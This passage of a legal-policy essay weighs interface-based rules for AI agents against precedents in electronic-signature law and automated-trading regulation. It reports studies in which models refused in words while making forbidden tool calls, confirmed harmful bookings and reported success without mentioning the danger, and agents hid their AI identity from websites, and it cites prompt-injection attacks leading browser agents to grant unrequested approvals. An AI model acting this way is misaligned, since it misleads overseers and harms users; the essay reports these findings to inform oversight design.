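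The quality of the safeguards matters as well as their presence. In an earlier test of Opus 4.5 in the same browser product, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Anthropic says browsers are dangerous partly because an agent can do so many things there, such as visiting addresses, filling in forms and downloading files. A regulator could directly require limits on these permissions.

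The success rate of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in a browser and found that injected instructions succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time when the goal was to spread spam and 40.0 per cent when it was to extract data. The rate therefore varied fourfold within one interface, depending on the effect of the action, which an effect-based rule could specify.

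The service that receives the action can sometimes prevent the harm even if the agent is fooled. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on pages with planted text that led them to grant access the user had never asked for. A gate on the service accepted an approval only if the user's task had named it. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with the gate, and the gate rejected all 103 requests, including repeated attempts. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the task did name it. The agents clicked in the same way throughout, but the outcome depended on a check that the service could also apply to an API call.

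Injection rates are also hard to find, which makes it difficult to base a legal category on them. According to VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, covering connectors to other services, and Google published none for Gemini 3. The evidence that injection rates differ by interface therefore comes largely from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

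### Speed and scale

Agents work more slowly when they operate software through a screen. On the tasks in *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 622 seconds through the screen and 141 through the command line. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the three models that worked both ways took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long through the screen. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* reports that an agent needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) to do a job in an administration panel by screen, against 8 calls and 12,000 tokens by API. Reflex sells software that generates such APIs and tested only one job, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the direction agrees with the other two studies.

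Of the measured differences, speed follows most clearly from the interface, because an agent that clicks needs a new screenshot after each step or batch of steps. Speed also affects harm, since someone has time to press Escape if an agent takes ten minutes, but not if it sends one request covering every boiler on a campus.

Even so, the interface is only a rough guide to speed. GUI agents in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' study took from 245 to 1,421 seconds per task, a wider range than the gap between the two interfaces for any one model. Speed per task also doesn't account for scale, since an operator can run a thousand slow agents at once. If the concern is how many boilers can go off before anyone notices, a law can limit the number of changes per hour, whichever interface the agent uses. None of these studies measured how much damage an agent did before a person stopped it.

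### Mistakes that nobody can undo

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that command-line agents should work more cautiously than GUI agents because their actions are more destructive, even though they receive clearer feedback. It recommends that GUI agents treat an application's existing protections as safety signals. A desktop program often asks for confirmation before moving a deleted file to a bin, while a shell command can delete a whole folder at once.

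This argument is plausible, but there appears to be no controlled comparison of how often the same agent causes permanent damage through each interface. Whether damage is permanent also depends on more than the interface. A developer can back up the files that a script may change, and a click on "Send payment" may be as final as any command. The harmful bookings in SEAM all came from an ordinary click on a final confirmation, which the agent could not undo.

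A study of reversibility would have to separate what the interface allows from what the service behind it stores. If the heating controller keeps old schedules, tenants can restore one that a script deleted. If it doesn't, a confirmation box might prevent a deletion but can't undo it. The box may not help much with an agent anyway, since the agents in the approval experiment submitted the injected authorisation every time, treating the confirmation as one more step in the task.

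### Identification and records

In the heating example, an agent clicking in the manager's session was harder to identify than one calling an API under its own identity. How much this matters also depends on what agents disclose and how websites respond.

Websites currently give agents a reason not to disclose that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) visited popular websites and a sample of less popular ones under fifteen declared AI identities. Sites refused an agent that declared itself as AI about one time in five. Most of these refusals appeared in no published policy, and they stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. Sites could not verify the name an agent gave, so an agent could keep its access by lying. A law that required agents to state their names would strengthen this incentive unless it also gave sites a way to verify those names. Cryptographic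 signatures could provide one, but hardly any agents use them yet.

Agents are also inconsistent about disclosing AI use when asked directly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on online surveys that asked which language models the participant had used. Perplexity's agent disclosed using a language model in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, but the agents as a group did not do so reliably. Websites could for now detect the agents by their distinctive input patterns, but these would be weak evidence in a legal dispute because a developer can change how an agent types.

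Neither study compares interfaces. To do that, researchers would have to make the same change through an API, a screen and a script, then check how often someone reading the logs can tell that an agent made it. No such comparison appears to exist. For now, the case for treating GUI agents differently rests on how the channels work. That is a reason to require better proof from some agents even if they make no more mistakes than others.

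The agent's own account of what it did is not sufficient proof. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 cases in which a model refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open-weight models also sometimes declined a request after they had already issued the call. In SEAM, models that reason in writing before they act often noted the danger to the person, confirmed the booking anyway and then reported success without mentioning the danger. The researchers discovered this because they scored each run from the server's log. An operator who has to show who turned off the heating would likewise need a record of the clicks, kept by software that the agent cannot edit.

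## Electronic signatures: naming a technology, a function or a tier

Legislators faced a similar problem of proof in the 1990s, when people began making contracts over the internet. A signature on paper helps show who agreed to what text, and many laws require one, but anyone can type another person's name at the end of an email. Some legislators named a technology that solves this problem, some stated what a signature has to achieve, and some gave more legal weight to more reliable signatures. The earliest of these laws are now about thirty years old.

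### How a digital signature works

An *electronic signature* is any electronic mark that serves the same purpose as a handwritten signature. The term *digital signature* normally refers to one cryptographic method, which *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) explains in detail.

Suppose the facilities manager signs a contract for boiler maintenance. The manager's software generates two linked keys, a private key that the manager keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It runs the contract through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single comma changes the digest. The software encrypts the digest with the private key, and the result is the signature. The contractor's software decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the result with the digest of the contract it received. If they match, someone signed the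 contract with that private key and nobody has altered it since.

In RSA, the leading method at the time, the public key is two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third, *d*. For a digest *h*, the signature is *s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*<sup>*d*</sup> by *n*. The contractor checks that *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* equals *h*. The software generates the numbers so that the second calculation undoes the first and nobody can feasibly work out *d* from the public key.

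The calculation does not show whose key it is, since a fraudster could publish a key under the manager's name. A *certification authority* therefore checks the manager's identity and issues a certificate, a digitally signed statement that the key belongs to the manager. If the private key leaks, the authority adds the certificate to a revocation list, which the contractor should check before relying on the signature. Engineers call this arrangement a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

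Even with a valid certificate, the signature shows only that someone used the manager's key. If an AI agent has access to the key, its signatures are indistinguishable from the manager's.

### Utah names the technology

Utah's Digital Signature Act of March 1995 wrote most of this arrangement into law. As amended in 1996, it let a digital signature meet a legal signature requirement if the signature matched a public key in a valid certificate from a state-licensed authority, the signer intended to sign, and the recipient knew of no problem with the signer's right to the key. A document signed this way also counted as written and as an original. In a dispute, the court had to presume that the person named in the certificate had made the signature and meant to sign.

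The Act also regulated the certification business. Licensed authorities needed a financial guarantee and a yearly audit, and a state agency was to act as the authority above them. The 1995 version restricted licences to Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and certain public bodies, but the legislature dropped this restriction a year later. Although the Act favoured one technology, licensing was voluntary and other kinds of signature could still be valid under general law.

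Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* reported in 1996 that Oregon, Washington, California, Chile and Germany, among others, had used or were using the Act as a blueprint. Biddle was more cautious, counting five states that had considered or passed bills modelled directly on it and describing California's law as different and narrower. The Minnesota Legislature defined key pairs and licensed certification authorities in a 1997 statute.

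The market these laws anticipated did not develop. Although Utah licensed a bank subsidiary, as American Banker's *Utah licenses Zions unit for digital ID* reports, Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, found that the number of internet contracts formed in reliance on certificates still appeared to be trivially small, "if not actually zero". One correspondent disputed the zero, pointing to a working system based on a "web of trust", in which users vouch for one another's keys. That system therefore had no licensed authority and would have fallen outside Utah's presumptions.

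The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made the state's role as a certification authority optional. Windley (2005), the state's former chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* that nobody was using the Act. The Utah Legislature repealed the Act in 2006 through *S.B. 20*. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* says the Act was repealed because PKI had failed to catch on in Utah and because the Act conflicted with newer, technology-neutral laws.

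### The UN and US laws name the function

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can adopt. Article 7 of its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce accepts any method that identifies the signer and shows approval of the content, provided the method is reliable enough for the purpose. UNCITRAL (2025), in the guide to a later model law, reports that more than 90 states have enacted the 1996 text.

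The reliability condition meant that someone who had undoubtedly signed could try to escape a contract by arguing that the signing method was not reliable enough, and the other party could not be sure until a court ruled. UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures reduced this uncertainty by listing conditions under which a signature counts as reliable, including the signer's sole control of the signing data and the ability to detect later changes. These conditions name no technology, but they closely match what a digital signature provides. A 2005 UN convention added a simpler solution by accepting any method that had in fact identified the signer and shown their approval.

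American law omits the reliability condition. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute of 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, counts any electronic sound, symbol or process as a signature if a person attaches it to a record with the intent to sign. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified as the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, stops courts from rejecting a signature or contract solely because it is electronic. BizWest (2000) quotes a fair description from a spokesman for a certificate company: a signature "can be pressing the number nine on my phone".

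This makes it easy to create a valid signature, but who made it has to be shown by evidence. The Utah Code's version of UETA attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act. A certificate, an email exchange or a login record can help prove this.

E-SIGN lets a state replace the federal rule by adopting UETA or by setting its own procedures, but those procedures may not require a specific technology or "accord greater legal status or effect" to one. Utah's presumptions gave certificate-backed signatures that kind of status. The one exception is for a state's own procurement, where it can require a particular technology. E-SIGN places a similar limit on rules that agencies make under the Act.

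E-SIGN's neutrality has the kind of limit that Reed found in older European directives. Where a law entitles consumers to information in writing, a business may send it electronically if they consent in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open the file. Congress assumed that a person at a screen would do this. If an agent opens the file and clicks the consent button, the click shows that the agent can read the file but is little evidence that the consumer can. The resulting contract is still valid, because E-SIGN does not let a court reject a contract solely for lack of this confirmation.

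### The EU sets tiers

Directive 1999/93/EC combined a minimum level of recognition for all electronic signatures with a stronger effect for the most secure. The eIDAS Regulation replaced it in 2016 and keeps the same structure:

| Tier | What the signature needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that a person uses to sign | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or because it is not qualified |
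| Advanced | A unique link to an identifiable signer, signing data under the signer's sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same minimum protection, though some laws and contracts specifically require this tier |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider | Equal to a handwritten signature throughout the EU |

The definition of the advanced tier mentions no technology, but the European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) acknowledges that in practice it refers mainly to signatures based on public key infrastructure (PKI). The drafters had described the required function so specifically that few other technologies could perform it.

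By 2006 all 25 member states had implemented the Directive's general principles, but people used qualified signatures "much less than expected". The report gives no count of them, but it describes thriving use of simpler methods, especially in personal online banking, where most customers identified themselves with one-time passwords. Those passwords fell within the simple tier when customers used them to approve a transaction, so the Directive already protected a practice that its drafters had not planned around.

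The tiers worked less well across systems and borders. Many certificates could be used with only one application, and the Commission described the result as isolated "islands". Member states could also choose which tier to require for bids on public contracts, which risked splitting the market by country.

eIDAS addressed some of these problems. It applies directly in every member state and requires all of them to recognise a qualified signature from any other. It also lets a provider keep the signer's key on a secure server, so that signers no longer need a smart card and a reader. A 2024 amendment requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds a person's credentials, by about the end of 2026. People will be able to make qualified signatures with the wallet free of charge, although member states may limit this to non-professional use.

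### Why few people signed with certificates

Certificate-backed signatures also remained rare in Europe, where the Directive's wording was largely neutral, and in the rest of the United States. If naming a technology had caused Utah's failure, they should have done better under these differently drafted laws. The comparisons are loose because the markets differed in much besides their laws, but low use under such different statutes suggests a common cause outside the drafting.

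According to Winn, the certificate company VeriSign installed more than 25,000 server certificates at financial institutions from 1998 to early 2001, but only about 345 client certificates. A server certificate confirms that a website belongs to the bank, while a client certificate identifies the customer to the bank. Both use the same cryptography. Banks wanted server certificates because they worked in the background and required nothing of customers, and had little use for client certificates.

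Consumers had little reason to want certificates either. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, notes that American law capped a cardholder's liability for fraud at $50, so online shops could accept cards and treat fraud as a cost of doing business. Biddle had warned in 1996 that under Utah's Act, someone who carelessly lost control of a private key faced potentially unlimited losses, while the certification authority could limit its liability to an amount stated in the certificate. This allocation of losses may well have discouraged use, but a technology-neutral statute could have allocated them in the same way.

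The Commission also says the main reason was economic. Companies had little incentive to build signatures that customers could use with other companies, partly because they did not want to be liable for those uses. Smart cards and long-term archives were also expensive. The Commission adds that the Directive lacked rules on checking certificates and on recognition between certification providers, so the drafting may have contributed. Kelm's *On the implementation of the 1999 European Directive on electronic signatures* summarises the study behind the Commission's report, which recommended work on making the different systems compatible.

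Law can create demand for a technology by making it compulsory. Winn describes a system that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set up in 1996 for reserving capacity on power lines. Companies must identify themselves with certificates to reserve capacity, and they belong to a closed group with shared rules. Utah offered only a legal advantage, to strangers who had cheaper ways to deal with one another. The European wallets will be a more direct test of the role of cost, since they remove the fee and most of the equipment but keep the legal tiers.

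Drafting mattered more for people who did not use certificates. The Directive guaranteed their signatures a minimum legal effect, whereas Utah's Act left those people to rely on general law until the state adopted UETA in 2000. A statute that gave special legal status to agents acting through APIs would carry a similar risk. If companies had no commercial reason to offer the APIs, most agents would keep using graphical interfaces, and the statute would not help the people who deal with those agents.

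### When the stakes are high

A defender of Utah's approach can reply that some acts are too important for a typed name, and that legislators still specify technology for them. A version of the licensing model survives in Nebraska, which approved DigiCert and DocuSign in 2024 and GlobalSign in 2025, according to the Secretary of State's *Approved List of Certification Authorities* (2025). Utah itself returned to the subject in 2023, with a law that defined a digital signature as a tamper-evident electronic seal equal to a notary's, according to the National Notary Association's *UT House Bill 470*. The Utah Code's *Electronic signatures prohibited* (2024) bars voters from electronically signing petitions to register a political party, although the state's general rule favours electronic signatures.

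These laws show that legislators want more assurance for some acts, but they don't show that simpler methods would have failed. Nebraska's list, for instance, doesn't show how many people use the approved authorities. Under the petition rule, the document's purpose determines whether the stricter requirement applies. The EU's tiers work similarly, since other laws determine which acts need a handwritten signature and eIDAS specifies what can replace it. E-SIGN also has exceptions based on a document's effect. One covers notices that a household's water, heat or power will be cut off, so a utility cannot rely on the Act to send such a notice only by email.

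The reply therefore supports specifying a technology in what a duty requires, once the stakes have triggered that duty, but it gives little support to a law that applies only to agents using a particular channel.

The qualified tier also requires human involvement in some transactions that AI agents handle, though its drafters probably did not intend this. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can be a signatory. An agent could negotiate a loan by API or by clicking through a bank's website, but if the loan requires a qualified signature, a person has to sign either way. Giving the agent the credentials to activate the signing key would put the signer's "sole control" in doubt.

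### Contracts that software makes

Most contracts need no signature, and people have used software to make them for decades. Both American acts cover this practice under the term *electronic agent*, which they define as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review at the time. The definition covers an ordinary order-processing program as well as an AI agent, and it does not mention an interface. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or the resulting terms. E-SIGN, however, protects such a contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which depends on other law.

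UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting covers any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, whether or not its output is predictable. A system is still covered if a person supervises it. The accompanying guide's examples include structured messages between companies' computers, screen-scraping bots that work through web pages, and a device that opens a pipeline valve to make a delivery. The same rules therefore apply whether a system acts through something close to an API call, a graphical interface or a physical device.

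Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it.

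Suppose the facilities manager's agent orders 40,000 litres of heating oil instead of 4,000. Article 7 attributes the order to the manager's company, whether the agent used the supplier's API or its web form. Under Article 8, the company might avoid being bound by the order if the mistake was not reasonably foreseeable and the supplier's records showed that the tank holds only 5,000 litres. The interface could still matter as evidence. A supplier who receives the order through an ordinary customer login may not realise that software placed it, and so may have less reason to suspect a mistake.

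Prompt injection is harder to fit into these rules. If the supplier planted the text that made the agent order too much, the supplier could not rely on the order, because it knew that the company did not expect it. If a stranger planted the text and the supplier had no reason to notice, the company probably has to honour the order. The company could argue that it had used the agent only to adjust the heating, and so had not used it "for that purpose" when the agent bought oil. This argument depends on what the company had set the agent up to do, whichever interface the agent used.

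The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and it governs only the making and performance of contracts. If the agent turns off the heating and a frozen pipe floods the shop next door, the shopkeeper, who has no contract with the manager's company, would have to claim under other law.

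## Automated trading: rules on the decision, the connection and the conduct

Faulty trading software can also harm people who have no contract with the firm running it, because many mistaken orders change the price for everyone in the market. Regulators respond with several kinds of duties. Some apply when a computer decides part of an order, some when a firm connects orders to an exchange, and some when a firm sends a great many messages.

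### When a computer decides part of an order

An order to buy shares has several *parameters*, such as the quantity, price and time. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, uses them to define *algorithmic trading*. The British version, in the FCA's *algorithmic trading*, requires a computer algorithm to determine individual parameters automatically, including whether to place the order at all or how to manage it afterwards, with "limited or no human intervention". It excludes systems that only route orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades.

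The exclusion covers only routers that do nothing more than pick the exchange. ESMA (2022), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained that software which splits an order into slices, or redirects the unfilled part to another exchange, is managing the order and therefore counts as algorithmic trading.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) takes an equally strict view of human intervention. ESMA considers that trading still falls within the definition when a trader approves each order, because an algorithm set the parameters. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. The briefing is not binding, but ESMA wrote it to make supervision more consistent across national authorities.

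A firm that meets the definition has duties under Article 17 of MiFID II to keep effective risk controls and to notify its regulator. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. According to ESMA, firms must in principle apply five checks before an order leaves:

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders too far from a set price range |
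| Maximum value | Orders worth too much money |
| Maximum volume | Orders for too many shares or contracts |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has repeated itself too often |

Traders may not override these blocks on their own. When software splits a large order, ESMA also expects the firm to check the running total of the pieces, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Firms must test their algorithms before use and after any material change, show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and assess their own compliance every year.

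The definition has become less useful for telling firms apart. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". The definition can also exclude dangerous orders, since a person trading manually can mistype a number. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. ESMA reviewed pre-trade controls after that crash. RTS 6 does not require the five checks for wholly manual orders, but ESMA expects firms to have similar controls under their general duty to manage risk.

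### Checks where orders reach the market

A regulator can avoid having to determine who or what decided on an order by placing the duty on the firm that sends the order to the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the *Market Access Rule*. The rule applies to a broker with access to the market, whether the broker is trading with its own money, acting for a customer or letting a customer trade under the broker's identification.

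According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the rule requires a broker's controls to systematically stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

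The EU has a related trigger, *direct electronic access*, in which a member of an exchange lets a client send orders straight to the exchange under the member's trading code. According to ESMA, the member must run its own checks on every client order, separate from any the client runs, and only the member may change their limits. The member must also investigate clients before giving them access. If the client is not an EU-regulated investment firm, the member alone is responsible for the client's compliance. This trigger is narrower than the American one because access counts as direct only if the client can choose the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, which ordinary customers of online brokers can't do.

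Placing controls at the connection suits agents that switch between interfaces. An agent might place one order through an API and the next by clicking through an app, but the broker can run the same check on both before they reach the exchange. The check mainly covers the account, the price and the size of the order. It can stop a customer with $500 from ordering a million shares, but if planted text tricks the customer's agent into spending $400 on a worthless share, the order will probably pass.

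### Counting messages per second

MiFID II has extra rules for *high-frequency trading*, which it identifies partly by counting messages, meaning new orders, changes to orders and cancellations. Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading* gives the thresholds as 2 messages per second in a single instrument, such as one company's shares, or 4 per second across all instruments on a trading venue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, Article 19*, made under MiFID II, calls a rate that meets either threshold a "high message intraday rate".

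The rates are averages. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, or 30,600 seconds, the thresholds work out as follows:

- One instrument: 2 × 30,600 = 61,200 messages a day
- All instruments on the venue: 4 × 30,600 = 122,400 messages a day

A program that places and cancels one order every second in the same share sends two messages per second, which just reaches the first threshold. If the firm also uses equipment that reduces delay, such as a server beside the exchange's own, and lets the system handle individual orders, it needs a licence even if it trades only with its own money. It must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones.

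A numerical threshold gives firms certainty, but a daily average can hide a short, dangerous burst of messages. A program that sent 50,000 messages in one minute and then stopped would have sent about 833 per second, but its average for the day would be 1.6, below both thresholds. A firm could also send 1.5 messages per second in each of two shares and stay under both thresholds. Markus Ferber, who led the European Parliament's work on MiFID II, welcomed the thresholds when the Commission published them but warned, as Pinsent Masons report, that poor calibration would undermine the rules.

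### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares in 2012. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders, called *parent orders*, and split them into smaller *child orders* for the exchanges. The SEC traced the failure to a function in SMARS called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function.

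On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new code on SMARS's eight servers, in time for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without counting them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

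In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

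MiFID II's definition would have covered SMARS because SMARS split orders, although its description as a router might have led someone to think it was excluded. The check on the running total of child orders is meant for this kind of loop. But these EU rules took effect only in 2018 and never applied to Knight's American business.

The message thresholds would have been little help, because they only determine which firms need a licence and detailed records, and neither would have stopped the orders. Knight's 4 million trades, averaged over the six-and-a-half-hour American trading day, come to about 171 per second. That is far above the threshold of 4, though the comparison is rough because the EU counts messages on each venue rather than trades.

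The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year and required the right kind of control. Knight had checks in the systems that fed SMARS, but its checks between SMARS and the exchanges were inadequate, so nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop new orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second. If most of them went through that account, an automatic stop at its limit would have triggered almost immediately.

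Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule.

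The Knight case shows that a well-chosen trigger doesn't guarantee compliance and that the exact position of a check matters. A similar problem could arise with an AI agent if its operator checked the user's instruction but not the actions the agent took in response.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and other derivatives, tried to combine the triggers in a proposal called *Regulation AT*, short for automated trading. The proposal defined algorithmic trading by who set the order's parameters and excluded orders for which a natural person had entered every parameter manually. Some firms that traded by algorithm through direct electronic access would have had to register. Traders covered by the rules would have needed risk controls and software tests.

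They would also have had to keep their *source code*, the human-readable text of their programs, and let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly, because the code contains their strategies and could become worthless if it leaked. A subpoena would let a firm challenge the demand in court. But investigators may need the code to find a fault like the missing counter in Power Peg, because order records show what a program did but not always why.

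In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would let it demand source code without a subpoena only if its commissioners approved. The compromise also added a trading-volume threshold so fewer firms would have to register. One commissioner, J. Christopher Giancarlo, still opposed the proposal, largely because of its source code provision. He became head of the agency in 2017. The CFTC never adopted Regulation AT and withdrew it in 2020.

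In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* in its place. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through pre-trade risk controls, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles apply whether a person or an algorithm decided the order, so the CFTC had moved from a mixture of triggers to the connection alone. Exchanges got much more freedom to choose the controls, but the agency gave up direct duties on traders that might have stopped faults before they reached an exchange.

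Reading the source code would tell an investigator less about what a language-model agent did than Regulation AT's drafters could reasonably expect it to for a trading program. The code around the model shows which tools the agent has, but its choice of trade depends on the model's numerical parameters and on what it has just read. An investigator would also need a record of the agent's instructions, the material it retrieved and its actions.

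### Two agents buy the same share

Brokers began opening their systems to customers' AI agents in 2026. Public launched such a product in March, Robinhood in May and Coinbase in June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside services. For the purposes of trading law, this connection is an API. The agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a separate one. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the requests it can make, which include simulating an order to get warnings, placing it and cancelling it.

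Now suppose that another customer's agent logs in to an ordinary broker's app and clicks "Buy". Some developers block this, as Anthropic does for its screen-operating agent, but others may not. Whether either agent is engaged in algorithmic trading under the EU definition depends on what the customer has asked for:

| Instruction | Does the agent determine a parameter? |
|---|---|
| "Buy 10 shares of this company now at €50" | Arguably not, since the customer has set them all |
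| "Buy €100 of this share whenever it falls 2 per cent in a day" | Yes, it determines when to place each order |
| "Build me a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers" | Yes, it chooses at least the shares and the quantities |

The answers are the same whether the agent clicks or calls an API. They also stay the same if the customer approves each trade, at least on ESMA's reading. In the first case, the agent might still buy 100 shares by mistake. The definition would not cover that order, even though software caused the error, and only the checks at the connection could stop it.

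The third instruction raises a further difficulty. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the clause on human intervention, which refers to a system making decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". That phrase fits the 2 per cent rule exactly, but fits a model that reads the news and forms a view much less well. ESMA's broad reading suggests that a supervisor would still include the model, though a firm could dispute that.

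Neither agent is likely to count as high-frequency. If the clicking agent needs 30 seconds per order and never cancels, it can place 1,020 orders in an 8.5-hour day, or about 0.03 messages per second. Sixty such agents would have to trade the same share for the same firm to reach 2 per second. The API agent could be much faster, but a retail connection lacks the special equipment that the definition also requires.

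It is harder to say who has to comply. A private customer is not an investment firm and so does not owe the duties in RTS 6. ESMA says that when another market participant's algorithm initiates an order, the firm that executes it is treated as trading algorithmically and is responsible for compliance. ESMA appears to have had professional firms in mind, but if the same reasoning covers private customers, the broker would owe the same duties for both agents. It would know about only one of them, because the other's clicks arrive through an ordinary customer's login.

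Industry guidance has tended to use the channel as a clue to whether a person is involved. A diagram by FIA (2022), a derivatives trade association, maps GUI and API routes to the market and leaves several outside algorithmic trading because a person at the client stands between the algorithm and the venue. That person's presence is harder to assume if an agent can operate the screen. A broker that wanted to avoid the duties might even prefer not to offer an API, so that it could say it had no way of knowing what had placed an order. The American approach has less of this problem, because the broker must check every order whether or not it knows what placed it.

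### What regulators have said about AI agents

In June 2026, Foster and Sherman, two Democrats in the House of Representatives, and five colleagues sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about trading agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether using a third-party agent reduces a broker's obligations, when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether many agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. They were also concerned about brokers' disclaimers. Robinhood, for example, states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect (Robinhood, 2026). The legislators asked for a reply by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published one.

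In March 2026 the CFTC set up a task force whose subjects include "AI and autonomous systems" (Orrick, *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force*, 2026). CFTC chair Michael Selig said in May that rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated companies might follow (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). In October the agency held a forum on whether and how its existing rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that invests its owner's cryptocurrency and asked who would be accountable for what such software does (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026).

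In the EU, ESMA applies the existing rules to AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA wants supervisors to look at how firms cover it in their annual self-assessments. It lists retraining a model among the changes that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This will be difficult with a language model, and even harder if an outside developer can update the model without telling the broker.

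FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC, has given the most specific advice. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, listed "trade execution agents" among the types of agent firms were exploring, and repeated that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral. By December FINRA was suggesting firmer limits. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's suggested safeguards for 2027 include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no agent access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

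That last safeguard restricts what an agent can affect, however it acts. A brokerage that followed it would have to do more than withhold an API key, because an agent working in an employee's session could still place trades by clicking on the trading screen.

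## Accessibility law: a functional duty backed by a technical standard

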